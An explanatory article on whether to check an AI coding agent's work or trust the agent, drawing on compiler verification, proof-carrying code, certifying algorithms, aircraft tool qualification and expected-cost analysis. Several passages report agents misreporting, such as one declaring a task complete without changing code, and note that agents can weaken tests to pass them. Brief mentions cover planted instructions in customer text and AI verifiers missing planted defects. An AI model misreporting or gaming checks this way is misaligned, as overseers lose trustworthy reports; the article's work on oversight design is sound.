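# Checking an AI agent's work before accepting it, or trusting the agent

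## What it means to check an agent's work or to trust the agent

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Software development agents write code, run commands and, where their owners allow it, change systems that customers are using. People who deploy an agent must decide whether to check its work before that work takes effect. In trust-based deployment, they rely on evidence about the agent instead of checking each piece of work. The alternative is an acceptance gate, a point that an output or action cannot pass until a stated check has succeeded.

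Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. The payment page responds slowly, the customer presses the button again, and the server sends the bank a second charge for the same order. Someone at the shop gives an agent a one-line ticket to stop the double charges. The agent adds a rule to the payment code that makes the server drop any charge with the same card number and amount as another from the last ten minutes. It simulates a double press, sees one charge instead of two, and reports that the bug is fixed.

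The double charges do stop. But a customer who buys a gift card for one niece, and five minutes later an identical card for the other, now gets both and pays for one. (The rule ought to have compared order numbers.)

Under trust-based deployment, the change goes live within minutes, and the shop learns about the gift cards when somebody compares orders with payments at the end of the month. An acceptance gate holds the change for a check, which helps only if the check can detect the mistake. A test might place two genuine orders close together and find one unpaid, or a programmer might read the rule and think of repeat purchases. If neither happens, the change goes live anyway, and the shop loses an afternoon as well as the gift-card money.

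V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, draw a similar contrast using a patch, a small change to existing code. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main concerns are whether it is correct and whether it fits the code around it. If the agent commits the same patch without review, the severity of a failure matters more, because nobody will notice a subtle error until it does damage in live use. The agent's consistency also matters more, because the agent will make the next such decision unsupervised. This conceptual argument assumes that a developer who reads a bad patch will catch it, which is optimistic. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) cites research in which developers struggled to tell correct AI-generated work from incorrect work but stayed confident in their judgments.

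### How a coding agent works

A coding agent works in a loop, which Ferris and Bonilla (2026) describe in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*. A language model proposes an action, a harness (the program around the model) executes it through tools and returns an observation, and the model uses the observation to propose the next action. The loop repeats until the agent submits the task or something ends the run. To fix the payment bug, the agent might search for the word "charge", open the file that turns up, edit it, run the tests, read an error message and edit again, going through dozens of such rounds before it reports back.

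Anthropic's documentation describes the work of its coding agent, Claude Code, as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The agent verifies its own results and doesn't have to wait for anyone else's approval. In an example from *Loop engineering*, an Anthropic guide for users, someone wants a like button. The agent edits the code, runs the tests and hands back "something it believes works".

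The belief can be wrong in ways that have little to do with programming skill. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how a practitioner's agent resumed an interrupted job. The agent inherited a clean working copy of the code and a nearly finished task list, ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete without changing any code. Anyone who read only the agent's report would have accepted the job.

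After the loop ends, the work goes through the usual steps of software development. Programmers on a team share a main copy of the code. To change it, the builder, meaning the agent or person that produced the work, submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes for review before anyone merges them into the main code. Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A merged change may not reach customers until a release, which puts a version of the main code into service, often with many merged changes.

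### Outputs and actions

The new payment rule is an output. Until someone merges and releases it, people can read it, test it or discard it without affecting any customer. If the agent also notices several hundred past double charges and runs a script to refund them, that is an action. It takes effect when the script runs, so if the script refunds the wrong customers, the money has already been sent.

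Whether an action is dangerous depends on where it runs as well as on the command. Deleting a table of orders from a practice copy of the database does no harm, but running the same line of code on the live database could close the shop for a day. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore distinguishes an agent's model, its harness, and the environment in which its actions have consequences. The paper also grades the authority that people delegate to an agent, from making recommendations, through taking reversible actions under approval, to changing outside state directly. An agent may hold broad credentials even if its model is weak, or have no authority to act even if its model is strong.

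Teams can often turn an action into an output. Instead of running the refunds, the agent writes the script and a list of the customers it would pay. This is slower, but it lets someone at the shop inspect both before any refunds go out. An output can also become an action, which is harder to notice. If the shop's systems automatically release every merged change, merging a pull request immediately affects customers.

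### What verification and trust each rest on

Verification means checking a particular output or action against a specification, a written statement of what the software must do. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines it from the user's side, as the ability to assess whether an agent's outputs meet the task's requirements. Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable when people can check its success, its compliance with policy and its important side effects using evidence from outside the model's own account. An agent's statement that the tests passed doesn't meet this condition, but a log from a machine that ran the tests separately can.

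Engineers traditionally distinguish verification from validation. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as checking whether the system is built correctly, and validation as checking whether it is the right system. The gift card example shows why the distinction matters. The agent's rule satisfies the ticket, which mentions only double charges. A verifier (the program, agent or person that checks the work) would find nothing wrong by comparing the rule with the ticket, because the fault is in what the ticket leaves out.

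V and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, define trust as a decision to rely on someone or something under uncertainty and risk. Aleti and colleagues distinguish that decision from trustworthiness, the properties of a system that would justify it. People sometimes rely on systems that don't deserve it and refuse to rely on systems that do. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) says that researchers who study automation aim for calibrated trust, which means reliance that matches the system's actual reliability. It also notes that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. A team's trust can therefore grow because everyone is busy, even if the agent hasn't changed.

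Trust, when it has grounds, rests on evidence about the producer, whereas verification rests on evidence about a particular output. Say the shop has examined 200 earlier changes by its agent and found three bad ones. If the next changes resemble those, the shop can expect about 1.5% of them to be bad, and it may accept that rate, but the record doesn't help it find which ones are bad. A test that places two identical orders provides evidence about the one change being tested, but almost none about the agent's future changes.

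Such a record also applies more narrowly than it may seem to. Zhu and Cai argue that results belong to a whole configured system, S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. Changing the commands available to a model, or the form in which it receives feedback, can alter what the same model achieves. The shop's 200 changes came from one configuration. If the shop swaps in a new model, or connects the old one to the refund system, those changes become weaker evidence of how the agent will perform. Zhu and Cai also cite τ-bench, a benchmark of service tasks, on which an agent that sometimes completes a task can be much less reliable when it has to succeed on every one of several attempts.

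### Where trust goes when a gate is in place

With a gate in front of the payment code, the shop no longer depends on the agent alone. A passed test suite means the fix is safe to release only if the tests cover the cases that matter, including repeat purchases, and the specification behind them matches what the shop wants. The agent must also not have weakened the tests, the machine that runs them must report every failure, and the code that goes live must be the code that was tested.

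Together, these make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a passed check to mean what people take it to mean. V and colleagues trace this old concern in computing to Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which pointed out that the user of a compiled program also relies on the compilers and tools that produced it, most of which the user cannot inspect. They see the same chain where agents work in sequence. A developer approves an architecture that one agent has written, and a second agent writes code based on it. The developer never goes back over the architecture line by line, and so still relies on the first agent when using the second agent's code.

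Ferris and Bonilla studied a case in which a trusted base failed. The operator of a healthcare business, who had no formal training in software engineering, used agents to build and run a live platform for scheduling, payroll and note-taking. She couldn't usefully read the code, so over six months she built up tests, monitors and reviewing agents. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened but didn't establish that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if ten of 100 checks crashed and the other 90 passed, the pass rate would be 100%.

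Adding a reviewing agent "moved rather than removed" part of the problem, in Ferris and Bonilla's words, because the operator then had to judge what the reviewer had looked at and what its verdict could support. The reviewers also came from the same model family as the builder, so they may have shared its blind spots. This single case doesn't show whether the checks reduced the platform's defects, but it is good evidence that a check can report success while the thing people care about goes unexamined. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* similarly argues that tests no longer count as independent evidence when the same AI writes both the code and the tests.

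Even if a gate only moves trust from one thing to another, it can be useful because some things are much easier to trust than others. A test for repeat purchases may take twenty lines. A programmer can read it once and then run it against every later change to the payment code, whoever wrote the change, while the agent's next thousand lines will be different each time. The gate is worthwhile when the trusted base is small, stable and open to inspection. It becomes less so as the base includes more untested monitors and more reviewers whose own reliability can only be guessed.

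Trusting an agent also depends on checking, since the shop only knows about those three bad changes in 200 because somebody looked. Real systems therefore mix the two. The shop might require tests and a human reviewer for any change that touches payments, and let the agent correct spelling on the help pages by itself.

### Why the choice presses now

Agents can now complete tasks that take skilled people a day or more, which makes watching every step impractical. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluation organisation METR, found that the time horizon of leading models was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half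 the time. A failed attempt at a long task can look much like a successful one. Zhu and Cai warn against reading such figures as how long an agent can safely go unattended. The figures measure how hard tasks are for people, using comparatively clean tasks and a success rate well below what many deployments need.

The volume of code that agents produce also makes checking harder. Ferris and Bonilla cite a practitioner whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with agents, and Aleti and colleagues consider it infeasible for developers to inspect everything. A team that tries to read every line will fall behind or start to skim, and a team that skims is deploying on trust without having decided to.

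### Where a check can sit

There are four places in the life of a change where a team can put a check.

- Before an action runs. The harness holds a proposed command, such as the refund script, until a rule or a person allows it. Permission prompts work this way.
- Before a merge. The pull request waits while the test suite runs and a reviewer, human or agent, examines the change.
- Before a release. The team runs the merged code in staging, a private copy of the system, where faults can appear that come from several changes acting together.
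- After release. Monitors compare the live system with what it should be doing, for instance by matching orders against payments every hour.

A check in one of these places is a poor substitute for a check in another. A careful review of the pull request does nothing about refunds the agent paid out while still working on the bug. A check after release isn't strictly a gate, because customers already have the change, and its value depends on how fast the team can detect a fault and undo it. Hourly matching would have cut the gift-card loss from a month's worth to about an hour's. A team can still gate part of the release by giving the change to a few customers first and to the rest only if the monitors raise no alerts.

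Aleti and colleagues would give this last place much more weight. They propose that teams treat released code as provisional, while agents continuously monitor its behaviour, its resource use and any signs of a security problem. They have not tried this out, and it suits visible, reversible faults far better than a leak of customers' card details.

The healthcare platform had checks at all four places. File permissions and the system's design kept production data out of the agents' reach. Each change went through tests and a separate reviewing agent, then to staging, and reached production only when the operator approved it. Monitors ran afterwards. Staging worked well for behaviour she could see, such as whether a page did what she had asked. The clearest failures involved properties she could know about only through other software. In the worst of them, a monitor wrongly classified legitimate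 long-running work as a fault and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform. Ferris and Bonilla list among their concerns whether a check's authority is narrow enough that a wrong verdict cannot immediately trigger a harmful action.

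## Checking each output or qualifying the producer: what compilers and aircraft software show

Engineers had to choose between checking outputs and trusting producers long before AI agents existed. Compilers, which translate a programmer's source code into instructions a processor can execute, were an early case. In the 1950s the FORTRAN compiler replaced large amounts of hand-written machine code, and checking every instruction it generated became less and less practical. According to Ferris and Bonilla, people instead published correctness proofs from 1967 and standard test suites from 1973. Later they checked individual translations, built verified compilers, and ran randomly generated programs through several compilers to compare the results.

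A compiler bug can make a program run incorrectly even when its source code is right. Ordinary testing catches some of these bugs, since testers run the compiled program. But engineers who write safety-critical software often prove properties of the source code, and Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that a faulty compiler can invalidate those proofs. Some companies switched off all the compiler's optimisations and reviewed its output by hand, which took a lot of time and made their programs slower.

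### Checking every translation

In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation a compiler produces instead of proving the compiler correct. They reasoned that anyone who proves a compiler correct must redo the proof after even a minor revision, which discourages people from improving the compiler.

In their method, an analyser compares the source program with its translation. It produces either a detailed proof that the translation correctly implements the source or a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently. A separate proof checker then examines any proof. The analyser can be complicated because final approval comes from the checker, which is simple enough to be almost "verifiable by inspection".

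The worked example is a countdown. The source program reads a number, say 3, outputs 3, 2 and 1, and then reads the next number. It is written in SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to inputs. The compiler turns it into a loop in the language C, which takes several small steps for each output. The C variables all match the source program's only at one point near the end of each pass, so the proof compares the two programs there. It shows that they start in matching states, and that from any matching state, the next pass of the C loop corresponds to a step the source program allows. By induction, the two programs match for as long as they run.

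No algorithm can construct such a proof for every pair of programs. The construction works here because this compiler always produces a loop of the same shape, so the developers of the analyser knew where the variables would correspond. The validator must therefore be tailored to its compiler. Its trusted base includes the proof checker and the mathematical models of the two languages. If the model of C is wrong, a valid proof establishes nothing about the program that runs.

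### Proving the compiler once

Leroy took the other route with CompCert, a compiler he described in 2009. It translates a large subset of C into code for the PowerPC, a processor popular in aircraft electronics. He proved it correct using Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proof treats the compiler as a function, Comp, which takes a source program S and either returns compiled code C or reports an error. The theorem is:

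For all S and C, if Comp(S) = OK(C), then S ≈ C.

Here S ≈ C means that if the source program S never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then the compiled code C doesn't either, and S allows everything an outside observer can see C do. As Leroy notes, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this theorem. The theorem rules out only silent mistakes, so ordinary testing has to show whether the compiler is useful.

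The project took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. About 14% of those lines define the compiler's algorithms and 76% are the correctness proof, which is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran 7% slower than those from GCC, a widely used compiler, at its first level of optimisation, and 12% slower than at its second. With the proof complete, users can compile as many programs as they like without checking any of the translations.

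They still have to trust four things:

- the formal definitions of the C subset and the PowerPC instructions;
- the parts of the compiler that Leroy had not verified, such as the parser, which reads the source text;
- the tools that turn the Coq development into an executable compiler;
- Coq itself.

Leroy worries least about Coq and considers the formal definitions the most delicate item, because someone has to make sure they agree with the language standard and with what programmers expect of C. He suggests expert review and testing for this, which can give reasonable confidence but not a proof.

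CompCert also checks its assignment of values to registers before using it. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage slots, while a program may use hundreds of temporary values. Two values that the program needs at the same time can't share a register. Leroy found the standard assignment method hard to prove correct, so he left that code unverified and proved a small checker correct instead. The checker confirms that no two conflicting values share a place and that each value is in the right kind of register. If the check fails, compilation stops.

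He shows that any unverified compiler can be paired with a validator that has a correctness proof. If compiled code is released only when the validator accepts it, the pair satisfies the same theorem as a compiler with its own proof. This arrangement is attractive if the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler. The drawback is false rejection, where the validator blocks a good output. No program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, so a validator that never accepts a wrong translation will have to reject some right ones.

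### Running code from an unknown author

People sometimes want an operating system to run code from an author they don't know. A cryptographic signature can show who produced the code, but in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula considered this weak protection because even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. His design relies on a proof about the code, regardless of who wrote it. The system that will run the code, called the host, accepts the code in four steps.

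1. The host's owner publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations that foreign code may perform, the conditions for each one (for example, which memory addresses it may read), and what must be true when the code starts and finishes.
2. The author compiles the program, constructs a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The host computes, from the code it received, the exact logical statement that needs proving. A proof checker then confirms that the attached proof establishes that statement.
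4. If the check succeeds, the host runs the code as many times as its users want, with no further safety checks during execution.

The third step prevents an author from attaching a valid proof of something else. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe.

Necula describes a trial with packet filters, small programs that run inside the operating system and pick out the network traffic an application needs. Filters were usually written in a restricted language for safety, and an interpreter inside the operating system checked their memory accesses as it ran them. Filters with proofs attached ran ten times faster, which Necula attributes to the fact that they were hand-tuned assembly code and needed no interpreter. They were only twice as fast as filters written in the safe subset of Modula-3,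 a conventional programming language.

The host's owner has to trust the policy, the proof checker and the program that computes the statement to be proved. The core of the proof checker is only a couple of pages of code. But the policy covers only safety, so a filter that picks out the wrong packets can still pass. Finding the proofs was also hard. Necula doubted that his method would scale to programs of realistic size unless compilers generated the proofs as they translated the code. This difficulty shrinks if an agent can write the proof along with the code.

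### When checking is easier than producing

Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one, and many everyday computations are also easier to check than to do. Suppose the online shop sorts four payments, 40, 15, 40 and 25, and the sorting program returns 15, 25, 40, 40. A checker can confirm that no number is smaller than the one before it. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) warn in *Certifying Algorithms* that this isn't sufficient, because the output must also contain the same elements as the input. The list 15, 25, 40 is in order but has lost a payment. Comparing lengths and looking up each value isn't enough either, since 15, 15, 25, 40 has the right length and contains only values from the input. The checker has to count how often each value appears. It adds one to a value's tally each time the value appears in the input, subtracts one each time it appears in the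 output, and accepts the ordered list if every tally ends at zero.

Sorting a million numbers by comparing pairs takes at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case. The order check takes just under one million, and the tallies take two million small updates. The bigger advantage is that the checker is only a dozen or so lines long and stays the same however elaborate the sorting program becomes. But it needs protection from the program it checks. If the sorting program can overwrite the input, it could replace every payment with zero, return a list of zeros and pass. McConnell and colleagues recommend that the checker keep a private copy of the input, or prevent or monitor changes to it.

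Often a program has to supply evidence along with its answer so that the answer can be checked. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm certifying if each answer comes with a witness, an easily checked proof that this particular answer is right. Two of them, Mehlhorn and Näher, adopted the idea after a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. One LEDA program decides whether a network of points and lines can be drawn flat with no lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network for which the program had answered no, together with a drawing of it with no crossings. They needed some days to find the mistake. Later versions return a drawing with every yes, and with every no they identify a part of the network that matches one of two small patterns known to be impossible to draw flat without crossings. The program is 900 lines long, and its checkers total 130. A LEDA program for finding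 the largest possible set of pairings in a network has 280 lines, and its checker has 26.

Without a witness, checking an answer can take as much work as computing it. Suppose a program answers only yes or no. If a checker could confirm its answers much faster than the program could compute them, nobody would need the program, because they could give the checker a "yes" and, if it rejected that, conclude that the answer was no. The checker must therefore do essentially as much work as the program. A verifier is in much the same position when an agent reports only that a bug is fixed.

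Checking can be as hard as producing even when the answers are more detailed. A priority queue stores items and returns the smallest one on request. McConnell and colleagues prove that when a program inserts n items and then removes them all, a checker that catches every wrong answer immediately must make at least (1/5) n log n comparisons. The checker's work therefore grows as fast as the queue's.

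They found two ways to reduce the work of checking. The first is to finish the check later. When the queue returns 7 as the smallest item, the checker records that every item still in the queue should be at least 7, and compares each item with that record when the item is removed. This adds little work per operation, but a wrong answer may go undetected for a long time. The second is to require more information from the producer. An ordered dictionary, a more capable store, also reports where each new item belongs in the sorted order, so the checker only has to compare the item with its neighbours and catches errors at once.

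### Tools for aircraft software

Aviation rules cover the choice between checking a tool's output and establishing confidence in the tool. DO-178C, a 2011 document from the standards organisation RTCA, sets objectives for developing aircraft software. The US regulator, the FAA, recognises it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show compliance with airworthiness regulations. A companion document, DO-330, covers the software tools that developers use.

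A tool needs qualification, a formal process for establishing that a project may rely on it, when it replaces required work and nobody verifies its output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) sets out this rule. It is an explanatory paper, not official guidance, from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart. In another paper, the Forum quotes DO-330's matching rule for tools that help build other tools. These tools need qualification when required processes are "eliminated, reduced, or automated" by a tool "without its output verified".

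The amount of evidence depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the software level. Levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor. DO-178C combines these two factors into five tool qualification levels (TQLs), with TQL-1 the most demanding. The third row below covers checking tools that don't meet criterion 2.

| What the tool could do wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
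|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, where the project also uses its output to justify cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error, without that further reliance | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criterion 2, as reproduced in Pothon's *Dissimilar tools*, covers a tool that automates one verification process and whose output is used to justify dropping or reducing a different one. For example, an analyser that searches code for arithmetic overflow falls under criterion 3 if it only replaces the part of a code review that looked for overflow. If the team also drops some tests because the analyser found nothing, criterion 2 applies, and the required evidence increases for software at levels A and B.

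A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives. The Forum's example of one is a generator that turns diagrams into source code for level A software when nobody reviews the code against the diagrams. A TQL-5 tool has to meet only 14, and its users don't need evidence about how its makers developed it. Compilers usually need no qualification, because the project tests the compiled software anyway.

By the same logic, a coding agent that wrote aircraft software would be a criterion 1 tool, but it would need no qualification if the team verified everything it wrote in the ordinary way. An agent that replaced a human reviewer could miss errors but not insert them, so its qualification requirements would be less strict. DO-178C ties qualification to a specific airborne system, so evidence from one project doesn't automatically count in the next. Zhu and Cai's point that an agent's results apply to only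 one configuration implies a similar restriction.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Some producers work too fast for anyone to review their outputs and are too complex to prove correct. The software that keeps an aircraft stable, for instance, issues many commands every second. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes Simplex, a two-controller arrangement for such cases. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the system, while a simple, thoroughly verified one stands by.

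Engineers work out in advance the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the system back to safety. While the system stays well inside that set, the complex controller can issue any command. If the system approaches the edge, a small piece of decision logic switches control to the simple controller. The trusted base consists of the simple controller, the decision logic, the sensors and the calculation of the safe states. Because the complex controller is outside the trusted base, engineers can replace it without redoing the safety argument. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

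The design depends on having a safe state to return to. The shop could keep its old payment code ready and switch back when a monitor detects trouble with the agent's version, but it has no such state after a mistaken refund.

### Where an agent differs from a compiler

A compiler receives a complete description of what its output must do, while an agent may receive a one-line ticket and have to guess the rest. A translation validator would have missed the gift-card mistake, as would any other check against the ticket. Ferris and Bonilla cite vague intent as one limit of their own comparison with compilers. They also note that agents act in environments whose state changes. A refund script that is correct at noon may pay some customers twice at one o'clock if a colleague has issued refunds by hand in between.

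In CompCert's theorem, the compiler is a function, so it always returns the same code for the same source. For aircraft tools, the Forum for Aeronautical Software lists how a tool's determinism is ensured as one of the things that may affect its qualification. An agent can write two different patches for the same ticket, so its past successes are only statistical evidence about the next patch.

Three person-years of proof can be worthwhile for a compiler that stays in use for a decade. AI developers replace their models every few months, so the objection that Pnueli and colleagues raised against proving compilers is much stronger for agents. The FAA lets companies keep using processes they established under the previous edition of DO-178C only if, among other conditions, they make no significant changes to those processes or to the development environment. A team that applied this condition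 to a coding agent would probably have to start again with each new model. A check on outputs still works after the model is replaced, just as the sorting checker works whichever program did the sorting. Output checking is therefore easier to carry over to agents than qualifying the producer, at least where someone can state what a correct output is.

Compilers also don't edit the tests that engineers run on the compiled program. An agent with permission to change files can, since the tests in an ordinary software project sit alongside the code it is editing, and weakening a test may be the quickest way to make it pass. The older designs protect against this because the author or program being checked can't alter what the verifier uses for comparison. In proof-carrying code, the host itself computes what the author must prove, and the sorting checker keeps its own copy of the input.

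## Deciding which outputs to check: what a check costs and what it saves

Some mistakes cost less than the check that would catch them. To compare the two, the online shop needs estimates of six quantities:

- p, the chance that an output is bad;
- L, the loss if the shop accepts a bad output;
- c, the cost of running the check once;
- s, the share of bad outputs that the check catches, which makes the false acceptance rate 1 − s;
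- f, the false rejection rate, or the share of good outputs that the check blocks;
- r, the cost of handling a rejection, such as a programmer's time to look into it and get the change fixed.

### The expected-cost rule

If the shop accepts everything, it loses L on a fraction p of its outputs, so trusting costs pL on average. If it checks, it pays c every time. It still loses L when a bad output slips through, and it pays r whenever the check blocks something, rightly or wrongly. The average cost of checking is therefore:

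c + p(1 − s)L + psr + (1 − p)fr

Suppose 4% of the agent's changes are bad. A check costs $30, catches 80% of the bad changes and blocks 5% of the good ones, and each rejection costs $100 to handle.

| Average cost per change | L = $5,000 | L = $500 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusting** | **$200** | **$20** |
| Running the check | $30 | $30 |
| Bad changes that the check misses | $40 | $4 |
| Handling bad changes that it catches | $3.20 | $3.20 |
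| Handling good changes that it blocks | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| **Checking** | **$78** | **$42** |

With $5,000 at stake, the check saves $122 per change. With $500 at stake, the same check loses $22 per change. Setting the two costs equal and solving for p gives the break-even error rate, (c + fr) / (s(L − r) + fr). For a $5,000 loss, this is 35/3,925, or about 0.9%, so the check pays if the agent gets more than about one change in 110 wrong. If p stays at 4%, the check pays once the loss exceeds about $1,190.

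Even a weak check can be worth paying for. At the $5,000 loss, this one would pay for itself even if it caught only 18% of bad changes.

The price of a check varies a lot. In *VeriHarness* (2026), agents that check several attempts at a long task and select one cost $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, having a team of agents review one pull request costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. The total also depends on how often reviews run. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* says a software team can have each pull request reviewed once, have it reviewed again after every update (the most expensive option), or start reviews by hand.

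The other quantities are harder to find, and some published figures look like them but measure something else. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, but that is a share of the findings, whereas f is a share of the good changes. The two can differ greatly. In the shop's example, f is only 5%, yet 60% of rejections are false alarms because good changes far outnumber bad ones.

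Handling a rejection can also cost more than it seems. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten command-line agents that check their own results. When a check correctly exposed an error, the agents repaired it only 49% of the time on average. The shop's r should include the cost of fixing the errors the agent fails to repair.

### The chance of error after a pass

Out of 1,000 changes in the example, 40 are bad and 960 are good. The check passes 8 of the bad ones and 912 of the good ones, so 8 of the 920 changes that pass are bad. A pass therefore lowers the chance of error from 4% to about 0.9%. In symbols:

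P(bad | pass) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to repeated checks whose mistakes are independent. Each further check that the output passes multiplies the odds that it is bad by (1 − s)/(1 − f), about 0.21 here. Passing a second check would lower the chance of error to 0.2%. But the shop shouldn't buy a second check at the same price, because the chance of error after one pass is just below the break-even rate. The second check would cost 87 cents more than it saved, and the loss would be larger if both checks tended to miss the same faults.

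In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a chip company whose engineers didn't review code by default, because their testing was so thorough that review added little reliability. The company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that a check is worth doing only if its result could change what happens next. In their example, an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago can send routine printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. At still higher stakes, an imperfect check stops being useful, because even a pass leaves too much risk. Suppose abandoning a change would cost the shop $1,000. Once the possible loss exceeds $115,000, the 0.9% chance of error that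 remains after a pass costs more than $1,000 on average, so the shop should abandon the change or find a better check.

Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle and tested it on simulated tasks in which acting without checks caused harm about two-thirds of the time. The gate used a third fewer resources on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither policy approved a harmful action at the gate. However, the gate let only 44% of cases proceed.

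### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for delay. If the double-charging bug costs the shop $300 an hour, a 20-minute review of the fix adds $100 to the cost of checking. The total is then $178, still slightly less than the cost of trusting the agent. Lee (2026), in *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed*, imagines an agent that finishes a task in 20 minutes and a pull request that then waits three days for review. For this bug, that wait would cost $21,600, far more than any check could save.

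Expected cost is a poor guide when one loss could close the shop. A one-in-50,000 chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost, $200, as a 4% chance of losing $5,000, but the shop can survive a run of $5,000 losses and can't survive losing $10 million. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) therefore treats harms that are both irreversible and too large to bear as a separate class, for which detection and rollback can't be enough. The organisation has to prevent them, for instance by withholding a permission from the agent or by sending the action through a separate system with its own authorisation.

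Copies of one agent can also repeat the same error. If a hundred copies each change a different service and their mistakes are independent, about four changes will be bad, and more than ten would be very unusual. If a single misunderstanding would affect every copy, there may be a 4% chance that all hundred changes are bad, which would cost $500,000. The average loss is $20,000 in both cases, so the formula gives the same result for each.

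Both p and s describe ordinary work, not attacks. An attacker who plants instructions in a customer complaint that the agent will read can keep trying until a bad output passes. A check that catches 80% of accidental faults may catch no deliberate ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, therefore makes exposure to adversaries a separate criterion when deciding how much autonomy to allow.

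The shop may also not know p and s very well. Its record of three bad changes in 200 is compatible with any error rate from about 0.3% to 4.3%, a range that includes the break-even rate of 0.9%. Checking wastes $23 per change if the true rate is 0.3% and saves $134 if it is 4.3%. Checking is the better choice while the shop is this uncertain.

Guessing s is riskier. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test in which two AI verifiers assessed files of evidence about work on computer networks. Researchers planted one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot, in each of 24 files. Both verifiers accepted all 24, while a simple program that the researchers wrote for those kinds of defect rejected them all. If s is zero, the average cost is $235 with the shop's check and $200 with trusting. The shop can measure s only by running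 the check on outputs that it knows are bad.

Finally, the person who does a check may not be the one who bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide how much effort to put into verifying an AI's output. Even a worker who is neither biased nor lazy can rationally verify less than is good for the employer. If a programmer at the shop feels only a tenth of a $5,000 loss, the $500 column applies, and the programmer will skip the check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point about reviewers who skim when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote. Managers can respond by reducing the effort a check takes, which is easier than making workers feel more of the loss.

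### Sorting work by risk

Estimating six numbers for every change would itself take a lot of effort, so teams sort work into classes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes tasks by a set of characteristics, and three of them are enough for a first sort: how severe a failure would be, how fully anyone could undo it, and how hard the result is to check. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost".

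The risk class should depend on the particular action. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades each tool call together with its arguments, since the same tool may read one record or export thousands. An agent's autonomy can be a poor guide to risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), considering only the kind of action, rates a fully autonomous agent that can only read data as lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click.

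The shop could sort its work like this:

1. Estimate the worst plausible loss and ask whether the shop could undo it. If the shop could neither undo nor afford it, change the task before going further, for example by taking a backup, capping the amount or removing a permission.
2. Run every automatic check that costs next to nothing and can detect the faults that matter.
3. Multiply the remaining chance of error by the loss, and by the share of errors that a more expensive check would catch. If the result exceeds the price of that check, including delay and false alarms, pay for it.
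4. Accept everything else, but examine a random sample so that the estimate of p stays current.

A formatting change, which alters only spacing and line breaks, is the easiest case. In about a second and at almost no cost, a program can parse the old and new code and confirm that they have the same structure. This makes the check worthwhile even though the expected loss is tiny, and nobody needs to read the change. If the structures differ, the agent has mislabelled the change, and the shop reclassifies it.

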